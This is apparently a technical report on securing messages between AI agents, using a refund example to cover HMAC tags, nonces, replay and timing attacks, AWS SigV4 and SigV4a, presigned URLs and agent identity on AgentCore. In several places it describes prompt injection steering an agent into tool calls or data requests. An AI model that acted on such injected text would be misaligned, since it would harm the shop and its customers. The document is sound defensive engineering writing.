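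where K is a key for the session, s the session identifier, t the tool and args the arguments. Here ‖ means joining with length prefixes. By contrast, Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, a scheme for signed agent memory, joins the content, session and timestamp with the same symbol but doesn't specify how to separate them, which leaves that choice to the programmer.

Besides the tag, AttestMCP relies on a table of the tools and arguments allowed in a session. The software fixes this table at the start of the session, before any untrusted text reaches the model. For each call, it recomputes the tag and rejects the call if the result differs from the tag sent with it. It then looks up the tool in the table, checks the arguments against the entry, runs the tool and logs the call and its result. Maloyan measured an overhead of less than 0.1 milliseconds per call for arguments of up to 4,096 bytes.

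The session key stays outside the model's context, so a compromised tool server can't forge a call in the client's name. A call that the model makes because of an injected instruction still gets a valid tag, as Maloyan acknowledges, and only the table limits it.

The formula has no timestamp or nonce, so two identical refund calls in one session have identical tags. Maloyan leaves replay protection to a separate mechanism that uses timestamps and nonces. The tag should cover both fields, since an attacker could otherwise replace them in a captured call and resend it.

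### Checking a message step by step

When a request arrives, the ordinary code around the payments agent's model can check it in this order.

1. Parse the envelope strictly. Reject duplicate names, missing fields and numbers outside the safe range.
2. Look up the key identifier in a local list, and confirm that the key belongs to the named sender. The list should also fix the hash function, so that an attacker can't choose a weaker one.
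3. Hash the request and compare the result with the content hash. Then put the envelope in canonical form and compute the tag.
4. Compare the computed tag with the received one in constant time, as explained below.
5. Check that the timestamp falls within the time window and that the recipient and task are correct.
6. Record the nonce in a single atomic operation, meaning one that no other program can interrupt. Reject the message if the nonce is already there.

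Only then should the request reach the model or the payment tool.

The protocol also needs a rule for unknown fields. If the tag covers only a fixed list of fields, an attacker can add another, such as an instruction to send the money to a different account, and a carelessly written program may follow it. Ghosh's design rejects any envelope with an unknown field. Qiu and colleagues' design accepts unknown fields but includes them in the signature.

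The payments agent must record a nonce only after the message's tag passes the check. Otherwise, someone who saw a genuine request in the queue could send an invalid message with the same nonce, and the agent would reject the genuine request as a replay. They could also fill the store with made-up nonces. Ghosh also leaves the nonce unrecorded when a message is addressed to a different receiver or when the receiver lacks the definitions it needs to read the request, since the sender may legitimately resend the message.

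The time check can come before the tag check, as it does in Kodathala. This order is safe because the tag check still covers the timestamp, and it saves the receiver from checking the tags of old messages.

### How a comparison can leak the tag

An ordinary comparison of two strings may stop at the first byte that differs. A tag whose first byte is wrong then fails slightly sooner than one whose first byte is right, and an attacker who can measure the difference can find the correct tag one byte at a time.

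The attacker writes a request for $1,200 and sends it with each of the 256 possible first bytes of the tag. The byte that takes longest to fail is probably correct, so the attacker keeps it and repeats the process for each remaining byte. A 32-byte tag requires at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 different guesses, compared with 2²⁵⁶ possible tags. The timing difference per byte may be a few nanoseconds, so over a network the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times and average the results.

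A constant-time comparison takes the same time wherever the two tags differ. It applies XOR to each pair of bytes, combines all 32 results and checks only the final value, which is zero if the tags match. Most programming languages have a library function for this. The printed version of Maloyan's algorithm uses a plain "not equal" test, so a programmer who copies it should replace that test with such a function.

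If a program does have the leak, checking the time first limits the damage. With a window of 300 seconds on either side, the attacker has at most ten minutes to find the tag for a given timestamp. If the program compares tags first, the attacker can choose a timestamp a week ahead, spend the week working out the tag, and then send the request.

### How long to remember a nonce

The time window lets the payments agent delete old nonces. Without the window, the agent would have to keep every nonce for as long as the key was in use.

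Suppose the agent accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds before or after its own clock. At 10:00 it receives a request from a sender whose clock is five minutes fast, so the timestamp is 10:05. That request remains acceptable until 10:10, and the agent must remember its nonce for 600 seconds. At 200 messages a second, the store needs room for

200 × 600 = 120,000 nonces

or about 12 megabytes if each entry takes 100 bytes. A store that deleted nonces after 300 seconds would have forgotten this one by 10:05, and an attacker who sent the request again at 10:07 would get a second refund.

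The number is a maximum. If the store deletes each nonce 300 seconds after the message's timestamp, it holds only about 60,000 nonces when senders' clocks are accurate. Qiu and colleagues accept timestamps up to 300 seconds old but only 60 seconds ahead, which would reduce the maximum to 72,000 nonces at the same message rate.

Designs differ in what happens when the nonce store is full. Maloyan and Namiot keep the last 1,000 nonces per server, each valid for 30 seconds. Above about 33 messages a second, the client drops nonces while their messages are still valid, so an attacker can replay those messages. Qiu and colleagues' design returns a temporary error instead of accepting a message it can't check. Ghosh's software keeps 4,096 nonces per sender by default. When it drops one, it also refuses all messages from that sender with the same or an earlier timestamp. This prevents replays, but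 at 200 messages a second from one sender, the list covers only about 20 seconds, so legitimate messages delayed longer than that would be refused.

A five-minute window doesn't suit a queue in which requests may wait for days. In Qiu and colleagues' system, the receiving server checks the time when a message arrives and then stores it, and an agent can collect it later without another time check. Their agents collected messages after being offline for six and ten minutes. The shop could do the same with a checker in front of the queue, but someone with write access to the queue could then copy an old request back into it. A three-day window would prevent this but would require storing about 52 million nonces. For refunds, a permanent record of completed request numbers is probably better, and the shop needs one for its accounts anyway.

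### Clocks, copies and restarts

A clock that drifts by two seconds a day is off by 300 seconds after five months. If the planning agent's clock is that slow, the payments agent rejects all its requests, which is safe but looks like an outage. Regular synchronisation prevents this. The payments agent's own clock needs more protection, because an attacker who sets it back can replay requests whose nonces the agent has already deleted.

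Companies often run several copies of a busy service. If two copies of the payments agent keep separate lists of nonces, an attacker can send the same request to each and get two refunds. The copies have to share one store, and they have to check and record each nonce in a single atomic operation. If these are separate steps, both copies can find the nonce absent before either records it. Kodathala's gateway uses an operation that writes the nonce only if it is absent and reports whether it did. If the store is unreachable, the payments agent should refuse requests, since an attacker could otherwise cause an outage and then replay messages.

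A restart can also erase the list. Under Ghosh's rule, a receiver with an empty list refuses any message signed before the list was created. This blocks all old requests, though some honest senders will have to make theirs again.

### Honest retries

If the planning agent gets no reply to a request, either the request or the reply may have been lost. Resending the request with a new nonce is dangerous because the payments agent will treat it as a second refund. Resending the identical message is safe, but the payments agent may reject it as a replay.

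In Qiu and colleagues' system, the rejection has its own error code. If it is unclear whether the sender's last attempt arrived, the sender treats this code as confirmation of delivery. The sender waits one second before the first retry and doubles the interval each time, so the last attempt comes about 255 seconds after the first. Qiu and colleagues tested this by blocking the receiving server, and no message arrived twice. With a 240-second block, the server received all 52 messages in each run. With a 270-second block, three or four messages per run expired.

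After a message expires, the planning agent has to sign a new one with a fresh timestamp and nonce. The request should therefore contain a number that stays the same across retries, so the payments agent can recognise a refund it has already made.

If the payments agent crashed after recording the nonce but before paying, the retry would look like a replay and the customer would get no refund. The agent can avoid this by saving the request and its nonce in one database transaction, so that it finds the unfinished refund when it restarts.

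### Replies and missing messages

Replies also need tags, and each reply must identify the request it answers. Suppose the payments agent refunds order 80 and refuses to refund order 81. An attacker could withhold both replies, then deliver the "refund completed" reply for order 80 as the answer to the request about order 81. That reply is genuine and recent, and the planning agent has never seen it before, so it would pass every check described so far.

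Qiu and colleagues include the request's nonce in the signed part of the reply. The requesting agent's server passes on only replies that contain the right nonce and come from the original recipient. Including a hash of the whole request would be stronger, because the planning agent could then confirm that the payments agent had answered the $120 request and not an altered one.

None of these fields helps the receiver detect a missing message. Someone who can delete entries from the queue could remove a request to cancel a refund, and every remaining message would still have a valid tag. A sequence number covered by the tag helps the receiver detect the gap. If the payments agent receives numbers 41, 42 and 44 from the planning agent, number 43 is late or missing, and the payments agent can wait for it before acting on 44. The receiver can also use the numbers to detect when two messages,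 such as a refund and its cancellation, arrive out of order.

A counter could replace the nonce if messages always arrived in order, and the receiver would only need to store the highest number so far. On a queue that sometimes reorders messages, the receiver would reject valid messages that arrived after a higher-numbered one.

Sequence numbers don't reveal that the latest message is missing until another arrives. Regular signals can shorten that delay. When one agent subscribes to events from another in Qiu and colleagues' system, the publisher's server sends a signal every 60 seconds by default, so a longer silence suggests a problem. In Ghosh's system, a separate signing service also logs the hash, identifier and recipient of each message it signs, in order among the agent's tool calls. An auditor could compare this log with the payments agent's records to find a cancellation that the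 planning agent signed but the payments agent never received.

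## How does AWS Signature Version 4 sign a request?

SigV4 uses HMAC to sign HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and programs send to web services. It defines a canonical form for the request and derives a separate HMAC key for each date, region and service. According to *HTTP Request Signing with AWS Signature Version 4* (Backman, 2019), clients sign almost all requests to AWS this way. Amazon's code libraries sign requests automatically, so most programmers never see the steps.

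An AWS customer signs requests using an access key ID and a secret access key. The customer sends the access key ID with every request to identify the key, but does not send the secret access key, which is 40 characters long in the example below.

AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header* works through an example request with sample keys. At midnight UTC on May 24, 2013, a client asks S3, Amazon's file storage service, for the first ten bytes of the file test.txt. The file is in examplebucket, a bucket (a named container for files) in us-east-1, the AWS region in Northern Virginia. The shop's planning agent would send the same kind of request to fetch a delivery record from S3.

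### The canonical request

The client first writes the request in a canonical form with six parts: the method, path, query string, headers, signed header names and body hash. These parts take up ten lines in the example.

| Line | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GET` | Method: GET to read, PUT to upload, DELETE to delete |
| 2 | `/test.txt` | Path: the address from the slash after the domain name up to any question mark |
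| 3 | (empty) | Query string: the parameters after the question mark, sorted by name (this request has none) |
| 4 | `host:examplebucket.s3.amazonaws.com` | Headers: one per line, with names in lowercase and in alphabetical order |
| 5 | `range:bytes=0-9` | Second header: the part of the file to send |
| 6 | `x-amz-content-sha256:e3b0c44298fc1c149afbf4c8996fb92427ae41e4649b934ca495991b7852b855` | Third header: the hash of the body |
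| 7 | `x-amz-date:20130524T000000Z` | Fourth header: the time |
| 8 | (empty) | End of the headers |
| 9 | `host;range;x-amz-content-sha256;x-amz-date` | Signed header names: the same names again, joined by semicolons |
| 10 | `e3b0c44298fc1c149afbf4c8996fb92427ae41e4649b934ca495991b7852b855` | Body hash: SHA-256 of the request's body, which is empty here |

Headers are lines of extra information sent with a request. The range header, for example, specifies that the request is for bytes 0 to 9. The second empty line appears because every header ends with a line break and the format adds another after the last one.

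In the path and query string, the client replaces every byte except letters, digits and four punctuation marks with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. Slashes in the path stay as they are. This encoding avoids the flaw in Amazon's first signature scheme, which joined names and values without separators. If a parameter's value contains "&", "=" or a line break, the client writes %26, %3D or %0A, so an attacker can't use those characters to move the boundary between two fields.

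The client and AWS must follow these rules identically. A client that encodes a space as "+" instead of %20 gets a different hash, and AWS rejects its request. The rules also vary by service. S3 keeps repeated slashes in a path because "my-object//example//photo.user" is a legitimate file name. In Backman's example for another service, the client resolves the ".." and encodes the percent sign a second time, turning "/a/../long/path%20name/" into "/long/path%2520name/".

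### From the secret key to the signature

The client hashes the canonical request with SHA-256 and puts the result on the last line of a second text, the string to sign:

```
AWS4-HMAC-SHA256
20130524T000000Z
20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request
7344ae5b7ee6c3e7e6b0fe0640412a37625d1fbfff95c48bbb2dc43964946972
```

The first two lines give the algorithm and the time. The third is the credential scope, which limits the signature to one date, region and service.

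The client doesn't sign this text with the secret access key itself. It runs HMAC-SHA256 four times to derive a signing key, and each result becomes the key for the next step:

```
DateKey              = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, "20130524")
DateRegionKey        = HMAC(DateKey, "us-east-1")
DateRegionServiceKey = HMAC(DateRegionKey, "s3")
SigningKey           = HMAC(DateRegionServiceKey, "aws4_request")
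```

A fifth HMAC, with the signing key as its key and the string to sign as its message, produces the signature. The client writes it in hexadecimal and adds it to the request in the Authorization header. This header begins with the name of the algorithm, AWS4-HMAC-SHA256, and continues with three fields separated by commas:

| Field | Value in the example | What it tells AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE/20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request` | Which access key the client used, and the credential scope |
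| SignedHeaders | `host;range;x-amz-content-sha256;x-amz-date` | Which headers to include when checking |
| Signature | `f0e8bdb87c964420e857bd35b5d6ed310bd44f0170aba48dd91039c6036bdb41` | The result of the fifth HMAC |

S3 rebuilds the canonical request from what it received, using the list of signed headers, and computes the signature again. If the two signatures match, the sender had the right key, and S3 then checks whether that customer may read the file.

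Huynh and Kerssens, in *Security Evaluation on Amazon Web Services' REST API Authentication Protocol*, tested these checks from the outside in early 2020. They found that AWS computes the signature last, after it has confirmed that the required fields are present, that the date in the scope matches the request's date, and that the access key ID exists. They also looked for a timing leak in the signature comparison, but because AWS forbids flooding its servers, they used their own server running Escher, an open-source scheme modelled on SigV4. Responses became very slightly slower as more bits of the signature were wrong, with a correlation of 0.12. They took this as a hint that a timing attack might work, but a comparison that stops at the first wrong byte would produce the opposite pattern. The result is weak evidence about Escher and almost none about AWS.

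### What a thief can do with a signing key

Nobody knows a practical way to recover an HMAC key from its output, so someone who steals one key in the chain can compute the keys after it but not the ones before it.

| Stolen key | Requests the thief can sign |
|---|---|
| Secret access key | Any date, region and service |
| DateKey | May 24, 2013, in any region and service |
| DateRegionKey | May 24, 2013, in us-east-1, for any service |
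| DateRegionServiceKey or SigningKey | May 24, 2013, in us-east-1, for S3 only |

AWS (2020) explains in a set of slides that it uses this design to avoid exposing the long-term secret and to reduce the damage if a short-term key leaks. A customer with many servers can keep the secret access key on one machine and send the others only the current signing key. On Amazon's side, a central system that stores the secrets can likewise derive the day's key for S3 in us-east-1 and pass it to the servers there, which can then check requests without holding the secret. *Parameter Based Key Derivation*, a 2012 Amazon patent application by Roth, Behm and colleagues, describes the chain as a series of keys whose permitted use narrows at each step. As with any shared key, a server that can verify a customer's requests can also forge them within the key's scope.

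The scope doesn't limit what the thief can do inside S3. If the customer's permissions allow it, the thief could use the signing key from the example to delete files as well as read test.txt. The key can also be used after its date. AWS describes a signing key as valid for up to seven days, because S3 accepts links that last that long. On May 26, the thief could no longer send an ordinary request dated May 24, but could still create a link with that date that is valid for a week.

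### What the signature covers and what it leaves out

| Part of the exchange | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|
| Method, path and query string | Yes |
| Time, region and service | Yes |
| The host header and headers that start with "x-amz-" | Yes, with one harmless exception |
| Other headers | Only if the client lists them in SignedHeaders |
| Body | Yes, unless the client marks it as unsigned |
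| Response | No |

The client has to sign the host header because it contains the destination. In the example it also contains the name of the bucket, so if the header weren't signed, an attacker could send the same signed request to another bucket that has a test.txt. The client also has to sign headers that start with "x-amz-", which carry the time and instructions to AWS, such as which class of storage to use for an upload. The exception is x-amz-content-sha256, which the client may leave unsigned because S3 uses its value as the last line of the canonical request anyway. If a request has a Content-Type header, AWS requires the client to sign that too.

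Signing the remaining headers is optional but sensible. If the client had left the Range header unsigned, someone who intercepted the request could have deleted it and received all of test.txt instead of ten bytes. Signing Range alone wouldn't prevent this, because a related HTTP header, If-Range, can make a server ignore the range and send the whole file. That is probably why S3 rejects any request that adds an unsigned If-Range when a link's signature covers Range.

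A proxy, which is a server that passes requests along, may rewrite headers such as Connection, User-Agent and Transfer-Encoding. If a proxy changed a header that the client had signed, AWS would compute a different signature and reject a genuine request. AWS therefore tells clients not to sign these headers.

An attacker can freely alter headers that the signature doesn't cover. Huynh and Kerssens added an unsigned Transfer-Encoding header to signed requests to test whether they could hide a second request inside the body of the first. This attack works when two servers in a row disagree about where a request ends. Amazon's servers returned errors or closed the connection. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers ran only the detection step to avoid disrupting other customers.

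A client that doesn't want to hash a body, perhaps because the file is very large, can write UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD in place of the hash. S3 then accepts any body with that signature. When Huynh and Kerssens changed the body of such a request, the signature remained valid, but changing any signed part invalidated it. A bucket's owner can block unsigned uploads with a rule described in AWS's *Amazon S3 Signature Version 4 Authentication Specific Policy Keys*. For uploads in chunks, the client uses another fixed string in place of the body hash, so the first signature covers only the headers. The client then signs each chunk separately.

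SigV4 doesn't protect the response. If an agent fetches a delivery record over plain HTTP, an attacker on the network can replace the record, and the agent has no signature to check. HTTPS prevents this on the connection. *Dynamic response signing capability in a distributed system*, an Amazon patent (Roth and Brandwine, 2019), describes a separate way to sign responses with a key derived from information that both sides share.

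### Time limits and repeated requests

AWS rejects a request whose timestamp is too old, but the limit depends on the service. According to AWS, a request must arrive within five minutes of its timestamp in most cases, and within 15 minutes for S3. AWS's *How do I resolve the "Signature expired" error* also gives a five-minute limit for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. Huynh and Kerssens resent requests once a minute and measured a 15-minute limit for IAM, the AWS service that manages users and permissions. AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* describes the limits for ordinary signatures as unpublished and warns customers not to depend on them.

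SigV4 has no nonce, so AWS will accept an identical request repeatedly until it expires. In *Presigned URLs are technically a security vuln*, Iaso (2026) attributes this choice to the overhead of tracking nonces. Iaso works for Tigris, a storage company that also uses SigV4. At 10,000 requests a second and with a 15-minute window, all the servers would have to share a list of nine million nonces, whereas checking a timestamp requires only a clock.

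Huynh and Kerssens confirmed that replays work. They passed their own requests through a proxy, as an attacker on an unencrypted network might, and sent copies to S3 and IAM. AWS processed the copies of both read and write requests. Someone who captures the request for test.txt can therefore read those ten bytes for 15 minutes without a key.

A repeated upload can do more harm. Suppose the shop uploads a refund policy with a $1,000 limit, then five minutes later uploads a corrected policy with a $100 limit. An attacker who captured the first upload can send it again and restore the $1,000 limit. If the client signed the body, the attacker can't choose a different limit or a different file. A payment service that used SigV4 would need its own record of completed request numbers to reject repeats.

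HTTPS makes requests hard to capture on the network. IAM accepted only HTTPS when Huynh and Kerssens tested it, but S3 also accepted plain HTTP. Encryption doesn't help if a proxy or a debugging log at one end records the whole request, including its Authorization header.

The time limit also doesn't stop a client from signing a request with a future timestamp. AWS will accept the request when that time comes if the credentials are still valid. An attacker who can use a customer's signing software for a few minutes could therefore sign requests to send next week.

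### Presigned URLs

A client can put the signature into a web address instead of a header. The result is a presigned URL, a link that lets anyone who has it make one particular request. AWS's *Authenticating Requests* gives an example that shares test.txt for 24 hours. The link consists of the file's address and these parameters:

| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X-Amz-Algorithm | AWS4-HMAC-SHA256 | The signing method |
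| X-Amz-Credential | AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE/20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request | Access key ID and credential scope |
| X-Amz-Date | 20130524T000000Z | When the link starts to work |
| X-Amz-Expires | 86400 | Lifetime in seconds |
| X-Amz-SignedHeaders | host | The only header that the signature covers |
| X-Amz-Signature | aeeed9bbccd4d02ee5c0109b86d86835f995330da4c265957d157751f604d404 | Result of the final HMAC |

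The calculation is almost the same as before. The canonical query string contains every parameter except the signature, so nobody can extend the expiry time without invalidating the link. The body hash is always UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD, because whoever creates an upload link doesn't yet know what someone will upload. The holder of an upload link can therefore send any content, and S3 will replace an existing file with the same name.

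X-Amz-Expires sets how long a presigned URL is valid, from 1 second to 604,800 seconds (seven days). S3 checks it only when a request arrives, so a download that starts just before the deadline can finish after it. The URL can be used repeatedly until it expires. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* calls such URLs bearer tokens, meaning credentials that work for anyone who has them. Iaso points out that they end up in chat messages, browser histories and code comments. An agent that receives one as text could also leak it by quoting it in a reply.

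The owner of a bucket can stop a presigned URL from working by blocking access to the one file it links to, because AWS checks the signer's permissions when someone uses the link, not when the signer creates it. This may also lock out legitimate users. The owner can also set a rule in advance that rejects presigned URLs more than ten minutes old, or all of them. Iaso is therefore slightly too pessimistic in writing that there is no real way to cancel a single link without disabling the access key behind it, which cancels every other link made with that key.

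### Temporary credentials

A secret access key that works for years is dangerous to leave on a server. The AWS Security Token Service (STS) issues temporary credentials instead, which consist of an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. STS also returns their expiration time.

The client derives a signing key from the temporary secret in the usual four steps and sends the session token, which AWS needs to check the request, in the x-amz-security-token header. Some services require the client to sign this header, while others require the client to add it after calculating the signature. Someone who captures the request can see the token and the access key ID and can repeat the request for a few minutes. They can't sign a new request without the temporary secret.

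Programs usually get these credentials through a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a session. A session lasts one hour by default if the program requests the role from STS. Credentials for a virtual server on EC2, Amazon's server rental service, last about six hours. Everything signed with temporary credentials stops working when they expire. If a program creates a seven-day presigned URL with credentials that expire in one hour, the URL works for one hour.

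Unlike the credential scope, temporary credentials can also restrict what the holder may do. For example, a customer can request credentials that permit only one action on one file. However, AWS warns that this approach is hard to scale because STS limits how often customers may call it.

### SigV4a and requests for several regions

Because the region is part of the signing key, a client must know which region will receive a request before signing it. This is awkward for a service that runs in several regions and sends each user to the fastest one. An AWS engineer writing in InfoQ describes this problem with an internal user-settings service. The team had deployed it in two regions and wanted the network to choose between them, but SigV4 tied each request to one region.

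SigV4a, an extension of SigV4, replaces the final HMAC with a digital signature from ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm. The client signs with a private key, and AWS checks the signature with the matching public key. AWS derives both keys from the customer's existing secret access key.

1. The client puts "AWS4A" in front of the secret access key and uses the result as the key for a standard derivation function built on HMAC-SHA256.
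2. It gives the function a fixed label, the access key ID and a counter that starts at 1. The output is a 256-bit number, c.
3. If c is greater than n − 2, where n is a fixed number belonging to the curve P-256, the client increases the counter and tries again. This keeps the private key within the valid range. It happens about once in four billion attempts.
4. Otherwise the private key is k = c + 1 and the public key is Q = k × G, where G is a fixed point on the curve. Calculating Q from k is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate k from Q.

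The credential scope of a SigV4a request has no region, so the client lists the regions in a signed header. The list can name each region, as in "us-east-1,us-west-1", or use a wildcard, as in "us-west-*" for every region whose name starts with "us-west-". S3's Multi-Region Access Points, which give buckets in several regions one shared address, require SigV4a, and Amazon's code libraries switch to it automatically.

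The servers that check SigV4a signatures need only public keys, so someone who breaks into one can't use what it stores to forge requests. But the client loses the protection of the key chain. AWS describes the signing key as the same for all requests, whatever their date, service or region. Someone who steals it can keep signing SigV4a requests until the customer disables the access key or, if the credentials are temporary, until they expire.

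## What does a SigV4 signature tell an agent about its caller?

Suppose the shop hosts its payments agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, an AWS service that runs customers' agents. The planning agent, which also runs on AWS, asks for the $120 refund by sending a signed InvokeAgentRuntime request with the details in the body. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* describes SigV4 as the default check on such calls. The shop doesn't have to configure it, and the payments agent doesn't need code to verify signatures.

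### From a signature to a role

AWS handles the call in four steps.

1. It looks up the access key ID in the request. The planning agent uses temporary credentials, so the key belongs to a session of an IAM role, say "planning-role".
2. It checks the signature.
3. It decides whether planning-role may call the payments agent.
4. If so, it passes the request on to the agent.

The third step depends on two kinds of policy. The shop attaches an identity-based policy to the role, listing what the role may do, and can attach a resource-based policy to the payments agent, listing who may call it. Under the general rule in AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS accepts a call if at least one policy allows it and neither explicitly denies it, and otherwise refuses it. The same page sets a stricter rule for calls to an agent. The role's policy must allow the call, and so must any policy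 on the agent or on its endpoint, the address that leads to a particular version of the agent. A shop that grants permission in all three places satisfies both rules.

By this point AWS has established that someone with planning-role's credentials signed this request, and that planning-role may call the payments agent. That permission is the same whether the request body specifies $120 or $120,000.

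The signature check identifies a role, not the agent, model or person using it. The result would be the same if the shop had replaced the model inside the planning agent overnight, if a customer's complaint had steered that model, or if an engineer with permission to use planning-role had typed the request on a laptop.

### Several agents under one role

Companies often run several programs under one role because it saves work. If the shop's planning agent and its marketing agent both use planning-role, neither the payments agent nor a policy can distinguish their requests.

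Giving each agent its own role solves this in a small system. AWS also lets a program set an attribute called SourceIdentity when it takes on a role. AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity* describes how this attribute helps administrators work out who acted under a shared role. A newer kind of role session, described in AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*, carries a user's identity that AWS services can use for both access decisions and logs.

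Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a more direct remedy that AWS was previewing in December 2026, which gives agents that share a role separate, verifiable identities. AWS bases each identity on information from the service that runs the agent, so the agent doesn't choose its own name. The shop could then write a policy that admits the planning agent and refuses the marketing agent, and could find each agent's actions separately in CloudTrail, AWS's request log.

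*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language report, gives the technical details from AWS's documentation. AWS compares the running program's environment with an identity template before issuing a short-lived credential. The credential follows SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs, and comes in two forms. A JSON Web Token (JWT), a short set of statements signed by the issuer, lasts at most one hour. An X.509 certificate, the kind websites use for TLS, lasts 12 hours by default, but an administrator can shorten this to as little as one hour. The preview supports AgentCore Runtime, AgentCore Gateway and Amazon EKS, a service for running software in containers.

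At AWS's annual conference, chief executive Matt Garman presented what is probably the same feature under the name AWS IAM for Agents. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), it gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. That may be hard to do for sub-agents that run inside one program, because the service that confirms their identities can detect only the program.

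### The user ID that nobody checks

Agents often act for a particular employee. Suppose the payments agent must record each refund in an outside accounting system, using the access of the employee who approved it. AgentCore can store each employee's token for that system and fetch it when the agent needs it. The caller specifies the employee in the X-Amzn-Bedrock-AgentCore-Runtime-User-Id header.

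AgentCore does not compare this value with any login. AWS calls it an opaque identifier and relies on the calling program to supply the right one. If the shop's staff website copies the value from a form in the browser, an employee named Tom can log in as himself and change the value to "maria". The website then sends the agent a request with a valid signature, and the agent uses Maria's access to the accounts.

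Signing the header stops someone between the website and AWS from changing its value. It doesn't help against Tom, because the website would sign "maria" as readily as "tom". Clients must sign headers starting with "x-amz-", but this header starts with "x-amzn-", so the rule doesn't cover it. A programmer who writes signing code by hand should add it to the list of signed headers.

AWS requires a caller that uses the header to have a second permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser, and advises customers to give it only to trusted roles and only for particular agents. AWS also recommends that the calling program take the user ID from the login it has already checked, never from a value that the user can edit. The shop should log each user ID with the role that supplied it, and should explicitly deny the second permission for agents that don't act for users.

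These measures make the website responsible for the user's identity. AWS recommends the header for early development and for companies that manage their own user names. It recommends JWTs instead for production systems with an identity provider, a service that logs people in and confirms who they are.

### SigV4 or a token

With JWTs, Tom logs in through the identity provider and receives a signed token that contains his name. The website sends the token to AgentCore, which checks its issuer, signature and expiry time. The shop can also require the token to contain a particular audience (the service the token was issued for), client program, or other details such as Tom's department. Tom can't turn his token into Maria's without the provider's signing key.

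An agent on AgentCore accepts either SigV4 or JWTs, but not both at once. A company that needs both can configure different versions of the agent.

| | SigV4 | JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Whom AWS identifies | An IAM role | The user or client program that the identity provider names |
| What the signature covers | One request | The token, but not the request sent with it |
| What a thief can do with a captured request | Repeat it for a few minutes | Use the token for other requests until it expires |
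| Whom a resource-based policy can name | Particular roles or accounts | Nobody in particular, although it can restrict the network |

The third row shows a disadvantage of JWTs. AWS's example uses tokens from Amazon Cognito that last 60 minutes by default. If the website writes a token to a debugging log, anyone who reads the log before it expires can request a different refund in Tom's name. A captured SigV4 request works only for the refund that its sender signed.

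Tokens allow finer permissions. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) summarises an example from Anshu Bathla, Prafful Gupta and Rohit Verma of AWS, in which one agent serves both a sales and a finance department. AgentCore checks the employee's token before the agent runs, and the agent passes the employee's department to the database. The database then returns only that department's records, even if injected text has caused the agent to ask for others. The protection is weaker for the example's document search service, because that filter operates at the application layer. AWS recommends separate document stores where departments need stricter isolation.

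Agents that act for no particular user can also use JWTs, with each agent registered as a separate client. Jinno (2026), in *I implemented IAM authentication from AgentCore Runtime to AgentCore Gateway*, compared the two methods for an agent that calls tools through AgentCore Gateway, a service that checks calls to the tools and agents behind it. Jinno found SigV4 simpler, since the agent already has a role and needs only one more permission. But that IAM permission covers the whole gateway, so an agent that can use one tool behind it can use them all. With JWTs, the gateway can read the claims in each token and allow one agent to use a refund tool and another to use only a lookup tool. To limit agents this way with SigV4, a company would need a separate gateway for each set of tools.

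### Who can act as the gateway

A company can also put AgentCore Gateway in front of an agent so that every request passes through the same checks. When the planning agent requests a refund, the gateway checks the request, then signs a new one with its own role and sends it to the payments agent. The new signature identifies the gateway and doesn't include the planning agent's role.

A caller could still skip the gateway and contact the payments agent directly. To prevent this, AWS recommends a resource-based policy that allows only the gateway's role and explicitly denies everyone else. The explicit denial is necessary because another role in the same account may have a broad policy that permits calls to every agent.

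The policy identifies the gateway only by its role, so anyone who can assume that role can sign requests that the payments agent will accept as checked. If an administrator gave developers permission to assume any role in the account, perhaps for debugging, those developers could send such requests without any change to the payments agent.

AWS's remedy is to add conditions to the role's trust policy, which determines who may assume the role. The shop specifies the source account and the gateway's identifier, so that AWS issues the role's credentials only when that gateway requests them. For an agent that accepts JWTs, the shop instead lists the gateway in the allowedWorkloadConfiguration setting, and AWS refuses any request whose chain of identities doesn't include the gateway.

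### Why only AWS can check the signature

All of these checks take place inside AWS. A server that verifies a SigV4 signature needs the caller's secret access key or a signing key derived from it, and AWS doesn't give either to its customers' servers. If the shop moved the payments agent to a machine in its own office, the planning agent could still sign its requests, but the payments agent couldn't check the signatures.

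Jinno (2026), in *[Update] IAM authentication is now available for MCP Server targets*, lists AgentCore Runtime, AgentCore Gateway, API Gateway and Lambda function URLs among the services that can verify SigV4 signatures. A tool server on an EC2 virtual machine or behind AWS's ordinary load balancer can't use this method, even though it runs on AWS, because neither EC2 nor the load balancer verifies SigV4.

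On the calling side, many agent programs can't produce SigV4 signatures. Jinno wanted to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with tools hosted on AgentCore. Claude Code can connect to tools through MCP but has no built-in support for SigV4, so Jinno installed MCP Proxy for AWS, an open-source program from AWS that runs on the same computer. Claude Code sends the proxy an ordinary MCP message. The proxy reads the user's AWS credentials from a file or an environment variable, signs the message and forwards it to the gateway, which signs its own request to the tool server. Jinno tested this setup by having Claude Code add two numbers with a hosted tool.

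The proxy signs requests so that the agent doesn't need its own signing code. It uses the user's credentials to sign whatever the agent sends, so AWS can't distinguish a request made by Jinno from one made by Claude Code.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows one way to distinguish a person from their agent. Coding agents usually set environment variables that identify the current session when they start another program. Steele's tool looks for these variables when a program on the Mac requests AWS credentials, and reports what it finds to an identity provider that Steele runs. The tool authenticates with a key that no other application on the Mac can use. The provider puts the findings into a signed token, and AWS copies them into its log. Steele's sample log entry shows the user "aidan", the agent "amp", the agent's session number and the Mac's serial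 number. A policy could use the same information to let a person open a file but refuse their agent.

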